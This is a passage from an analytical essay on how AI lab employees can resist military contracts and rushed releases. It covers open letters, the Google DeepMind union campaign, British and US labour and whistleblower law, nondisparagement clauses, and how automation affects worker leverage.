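A more useful reply is that workers should organize across a whole industry. Boag and colleagues observe that in the campaign against a Muslim registry, each company's public commitment made the next one easier. The signatories of "We Will Not Be Divided" were attempting the same thing. But a customer needs only one company to accept. If four companies can supply a suitable model and each has an independent 70% chance of refusing, all four will refuse only 24% of the time. A joint letter is meant to improve these odds by making companies' commitments influence each other,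 but it still fails if one supplier is determined to sell.

Refusal can also cause delay. The Pentagon needed about half a year to replace Claude in most of its classified systems. That delay might matter a great deal if Congress were using the time to write rules. Otherwise the Pentagon gets the same capability a little later, and Michael said it now wants several suppliers so that it never depends on one again.

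### Whether engineers should override elected governments

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, argued in the Washington Post in September 2019 that elected officials, not Silicon Valley, should decide how the state uses technology. Nadella had defended the Army headsets in similar terms, saying that Microsoft would not "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies". Both men had contracts to protect, but their argument doesn't depend on their motives. The nine engineers who refused to build Google's air gap were not elected. In 2026 Pentagon officials made the same complaint about companies. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) paraphrases them as objecting to too much private influence over critical government work.

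This objection is hard to reconcile with the previous one, that another supplier will always step in. If one always does, a refusal can't override an elected government's decision. A critic can hold weaker versions of both objections, for instance that refusals cause costly delays without stopping anything, but then the harm to democracy is also smaller.

Judge Lin's ruling supplies the best reply. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that under the ruling, the Pentagon may reject a supplier's terms and choose another product, and a supplier may reject the Pentagon's demands, but the government may not use other powers to punish the refusal. On this view, an engineer who declines a project withholds her own labour without reducing the government's authority, because elections settle what the state may do, not who has to help.

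The reply is weaker once a model is in use. A company that can alter or switch off software during an operation has some control over the operation. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon had grounds to doubt whether it could rely on Claude in operations, given the limits built into the model and the dispute over its terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, a presidential memo in June had already addressed the practical worry by barring suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that soldiers depend on without the government's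 approval. It seems reasonable to let workers and companies decline to supply a system, but not to let them control it secretly afterwards.

Deference to elected governments also assumes that legislators have considered the question. Legal experts told Fortune that US agencies can lawfully buy personal data from commercial brokers and have AI analyse it, which amounts in practice to mass surveillance. A contract that allows any lawful purpose permits this because Congress hasn't forbidden it, but Congress may not have foreseen it. Karp could answer that the remedy is to lobby Congress, and in the long run he would be right. Until Congress acts, though, someone at the company has to decide whether to sign, and neither executives nor engineers are elected.

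### Whom well-paid staff represent

Even if tech workers are entitled to refuse work, they may be the wrong people to decide which work to refuse. A software engineer in California is unlikely to be the target of a drone strike or to lose a welfare payment because of a faulty algorithm, and so may overlook harms that other people would put first. Adrienne Williams, Milagros Miceli and Timnit Gebru argued in Noema magazine in 2022 that AI ethics debates neglect the underpaid workers the industry depends on, such as data labellers, content moderators and delivery drivers. They wanted researchers to support those workers' own organizing.

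The wording of the 2026 protests gives some support to this worry. "We Will Not Be Divided" opposed *domestic* mass surveillance, and Anthropic's contractual ban protected Americans. Neither red line stops the US military from using AI to watch an entire foreign population. The letter's wording may have been tactical, since it copied the terms that the Pentagon and Anthropic were already fighting over. Still, it protected most of the signatories and left out most of the world. The red line on autonomous weapons was less parochial, because the victims of such weapons would mostly be foreigners.

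Unions have an answer they call bargaining for the common good, which means using a contract dispute to win things for people outside the workplace. Boag and colleagues give the example of the Los Angeles teachers' union, which held listening sessions with the community before its strike. Its demands came to include green space for children and a legal defence fund for immigrant parents. Amazon employees did something similar in 2018 when they wrote against facial recognition, supporting a demand that others had made first. They cited research by the American Civil Liberties Union, which had joined 48 other civil rights groups in asking Amazon to stop selling the software to governments.

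That is a good model, but the employees of 2026 did not have time for it, since Hegseth gave Anthropic three days. Also, nobody can hold listening sessions with the people a classified system will affect.

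## What employees of AI labs can do, and what limits them

Frontier labs are the few companies that build the most capable AI models. An employee who objects to what their lab is doing can complain internally, sign a letter, refuse a task, join a union, blow the whistle or resign. Staff at Google DeepMind in London have tried most of these, and in 2026 they began seeking a formal right to bargain.

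### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

The campaign began in February 2025, when Google dropped its weapons pledge. In April 2026, when Google was about to sign the Pentagon contract, DeepMind staff who belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted on whether to seek union recognition, and 98% said yes. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) makes clear that only CWU members voted, though headlines such as Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google's Pentagon AI Deal* made it sound like a vote of the whole staff. The published accounts don't give the number of members.

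In early May the staff asked Google to recognize two unions, the CWU and Unite, as joint representatives of about 1,000 people. They wanted Google to stop supplying the US and Israeli militaries and to restore the weapons pledge. They also asked for an independent ethics oversight body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

Google rejected union recognition but offered talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), this opened an extendable window of 20 working days for talks. In *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), the Communication Workers Union welcomed the offer and predicted a formal ballot within months.

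The talks failed, and on November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that can compel a British employer to recognize a union. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED report, quotes John Chadfield of the CWU, who said management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". It also quotes Tom Hewett, a DeepMind spokesperson, who said the company had "acted in good faith from the outset" and had listened to both opponents and supporters of the union.

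The CAC does not appear to have ordered a ballot yet. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, mentioned an "upcoming union election" on December 1 but gave no date, and WIRED had reported only that staff expected a vote in the coming months. Her sources were two anonymous union supporters and a former colleague of theirs, so her account is probably somewhat optimistic.

Before any ballot, the unions must show that at least 10% of the proposed bargaining unit (the staff they would bargain for) are already members, which here means roughly 100 people. Covington's *UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) explains that ministers can lower this threshold to as little as 2%. The CAC may also have to decide who belongs in the unit. The Wikimedia Foundation's British staff went to a CAC hearing over that question in October, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope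 negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). Estimates of the DeepMind unit's size already range from 1,000 to 1,200 people.

Union recognition ballots in Britain have become easier to win. Until April 2026, a union needed a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40% of the bargaining unit, or 480 people in a unit of 1,200. Now a simple majority of votes is enough, according to *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), a notice on the British government's website. If 600 people in that unit voted, 301 could win recognition for everyone. But a union with the active support of only a quarter of the staff would still struggle to threaten a strike.

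Unions also lose these contests. In June, the Central Arbitration Committee denied the CWU recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge, more than a year after the union applied (*Recognition Decision*, 2026). In November, staff at the video game developer Rockstar voted against a recognition deal (Kerr, *Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*, 2026).

### What a recognized union could bargain over

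Recognition alone would not let the unions bargain about weapons. Employees whom Steinhorn interviewed said that DeepMind considers only holiday pay and hours negotiable, not which contracts or technologies people work on. This is close to what the law requires. Under the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*, an employer that the CAC compels to recognize a union must negotiate about "pay, hours and holidays", and about other subjects only if it agrees to add them. The unions evidently know this, because Unite the Union asks to bargain on only those subjects in its *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*.

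Judges have read the phrase fairly generously. In *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017), an airline had refused to discuss most of a union's proposals for pilots' rosters. It argued that it only had to negotiate terms that would become enforceable rights in individual contracts. The Court of Appeal disagreed and ruled that most of the proposals related to hours or holidays.

By the same reasoning, the DeepMind unions could probably demand talks on whether someone who declines a project keeps their bonus, since that concerns pay. They would find it harder to demand talks on the right to decline itself. The Act has a broader definition of collective bargaining that includes the "allocation of work or the duties of employment", but it doesn't apply to compulsory recognition.

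The broader list still matters because much the same one determines which disputes British workers can lawfully strike over. In 1977, BBC technicians threatened to block the broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute, so the law did not protect the action. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have been a trade dispute if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused.

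DeepMind's staff are asking for almost exactly that kind of term. The law is uncertain, because a senior judge later doubted that a union could turn a political dispute into an employment dispute just by demanding a new clause. Staff might be able to strike lawfully for a personal right to refuse military work, but probably not to make Google cancel its Pentagon contract.

### What the law protects

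In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even without a union. It excludes independent contractors and supervisors, so a senior researcher who manages a team may have no protection. The action must also relate to the employees' own interests at work. A joint complaint about overtime clearly does, but a protest about what a customer will do with a model may not. The act generally doesn't protect employees who occupy an office in protest, or who stay in their jobs while refusing part of the work.

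Google's dismissals show how long the question about products can remain unresolved. In November 2019 the company fired four employees who had protested against its work with US Customs and Border Protection or its use of a consultancy known for opposing unions. Google said they had broken data-security rules. In December it fired a fifth, Kathryn Spiers, who had written a browser notification telling colleagues about their right to organize.

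A year later, prosecutors at the National Labor Relations Board accused Google of illegally firing Spiers and one of the four, Laurence Berland. They added the other three only in 2021, after the board's top lawyer changed. Berland later settled on undisclosed terms, and the board appears never to have ruled on whether the law protected a protest against an employer's customer.

In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins over Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google said everyone it fired had taken part in the disruption, while organizers said some were bystanders. The workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board but apparently did not get a ruling.

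British employees have much more protection if they act through a union than if they stage their own protest as a group. Employers may not penalize people for joining a union, and it is unfair to dismiss someone for taking part in lawful, official industrial action. According to Morgan Lewis' *UK Advances Trade Union Balloting Reforms* (2026), the government also plans to ban lesser penalties for taking part in such action.

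Whistleblower law covers individuals who report certain kinds of wrongdoing. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was written for frontier labs. It protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The law protects reports to managers or the authorities, but not to journalists.

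These provisions do not cover contractors or most engineers, although an older California law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal government activity, so SB 53 does not protect someone who objects to the Pentagon's lawful use of Google's models.

Britain has no whistleblower law specific to AI, but its general law protects employees and agency staff who report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, in Britain or abroad, if they reasonably believe the report is in the public interest. Most self-employed people have no such protection. A DeepMind engineer could argue that poorly supervised targeting software endangers civilians, though no court seems to have tested this. The law sets stricter conditions for going to the press than for telling the employer or a regulator. It gives no protection when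 the disclosure is itself a crime, such as a breach of the Official Secrets Act, which is a serious obstacle for anyone working on a classified contract.

### Liguori's resignation and the alternatives

Sofia Liguori tried several of these options before resigning from DeepMind over the Pentagon contract in October 2026. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids, and Biddle reports that Project Nimbus first made her question the company. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, she said management responded to internal concerns by encouraging staff to trust the leadership. She also took part in the union campaign and temporarily stopped work in protest.

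She also disclosed her employment contract, which contained a nondisparagement clause that forbade her, for life, to criticize the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend the clause in existing contracts because of Liguori's campaign. OpenAI similarly backed down in May 2024, after Vox reported that departing employees risked losing their vested shares if they refused to sign a lifelong nondisparagement agreement. Both companies could give way on the clauses without losing customers, but the Pentagon contract remained in place after Liguori resigned.

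British law voids any contract term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, so DeepMind's clause could not lawfully stop a worker from reporting a danger. It could still deter workers from criticizing conduct that is lawful but objectionable, and most objections to military contracts would probably count as criticism of this kind.

| Option | What it can achieve | Main cost or risk | Legal protection |
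|---|---|---|---|
| Internal complaint | A fix before release, if managers agree | Delay; managers can ignore it | Whistleblower law, for some subjects |
| Open letter | Publicity and a count of objectors | Retaliation against signatories | Uncertain if it concerns only a product's use |
| Refusal of work | Delay, especially if colleagues also refuse | Discipline or dismissal | Little outside lawful industrial action |
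| Union | A lasting right to negotiate | Months or years of organizing | Strong for membership; narrow on subjects |
| Whistleblowing | Hidden facts reach people who can act | Career damage; prosecution if secrets are involved | Depends on the subject and the recipient |
| Resignation | Publicity; an end to personal involvement | Salary, unvested shares and inside access | Freedom to leave, but contracts may restrict speech |

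Letters seem to have become much less effective at DeepMind. TIME reported that nearly 200 employees signed one against military contracts in 2024, but two years later Google signed its broadest military deal yet. Disclosure has worked better recently. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners used leaked documents to show that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services the following month. Employees had been protesting against Microsoft's Israeli contracts for more than a year, and the company had fired several of them. The protests may have helped, but Microsoft appears to have acted mainly because of the new facts.

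Resignation makes the most sense when the other options have failed, because employees who leave can no longer use them. Liguori, for example, can no longer vote in a DeepMind ballot. If the people most troubled by military work keep leaving, those who remain will be less likely to vote for a union that opposes it.

### How much leverage lab staff have

Steinhorn's interviewees think their position is strong. They told her that DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, and that the company worries so much about losing people that it hasn't made layoffs in years. The CWU has raised the possibility of "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on core products such as the Gemini assistant. A short strike could slow the next version of Gemini while rivals kept working, though it wouldn't switch off the current one.

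OpenAI employees gave the clearest demonstration of this leverage in November 2023, after the board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman was back within five days. No protest over a military contract has had nearly as much support or succeeded nearly as quickly.

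But the employees used their leverage to defeat a nonprofit board whose job was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit. They had several motives, including loyalty to Altman and distrust of a board that barely explained itself. Many also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. This complicates premise 4, that workers will use their pressure against harmful AI, because lab staff may push hardest when their mission, their loyalty to their leader and their financial interests all align.

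Equity also makes leaving expensive. Someone with $1 million in shares vesting evenly over four years who resigns after one year gives up $750,000. People who joined a lab because they trust it to develop AI safely may well be slow to organize against it. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that staff at Anthropic are unusually devoted to Dario Amodei, though some there are interested in organizing. An employee of a rival lab isn't the best judge of this, however.

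Automation could weaken staff more than either. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Using ratings from its own models, the company also estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reported that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the share in March.

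Staff have not necessarily lost leverage in proportion to these numbers. If Claude leads 26% of the work, people still lead 74%, and each of them may now direct far more output than before. A walkout by a few of them could therefore cost a lab more than it would have in 2018. The effect of a strike depends on whether models can do the urgent work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing the code that serves models to users, so managers could keep an experiment running more easily than they could rebuild a product.

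If the trend continues, management will gain the advantage. Companies will only need to replace enough researchers to survive a strike. The DeepMind organizers told Steinhorn that this is a reason to unionize now, and they are probably right about the timing. A union contract signed while researchers are scarce could outlast the scarcity, though an employer can refuse to renew it later.

### Rushed releases and disagreements about risk

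Workers developed most of the methods above in disputes over contracts, where the facts are fairly simple once they become known. Google's staff could disagree about whether to help the Pentagon while agreeing that it was the customer. But competent researchers can disagree about how risky it is to release a model even after reading the same test results. One might put the chance of serious harm at 1% and another at 20%.

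A petition is a poor way to settle a dispute over results that only twenty people have seen, because a thousand signatures add no evidence beyond what those twenty know. Publicity can also be dangerous when the concern is a security flaw or the information a model can provide about biological weapons.

Employees also have little time to act. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had followed its procedures but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. British unions must give employers ten days' notice of industrial action, according to Ashfords' *A guide to trade union reforms under Employment Rights Act 2025*, and must hold a ballot first, so a lawful strike could not have started in time.

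Specialists inside the company are better placed to stop a release, as long as executives let them. But giving every evaluator a veto could block many safe releases. Suppose twenty evaluators each have a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model. If their errors are independent, at least one will object 64% of the time. Requiring three objections cuts false alarms to about 8%, but it also makes it easier to override one person who has noticed a real danger.

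Workers who disagree about whether a release is safe can more easily agree on procedure. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to drop nondisparagement agreements that cover risk-related concerns and to let staff report such concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. A union could also demand a minimum testing period, or a rule that evaluators' written objections go to the board before launch. In Britain, it could negotiate over either only if the employer agreed to.
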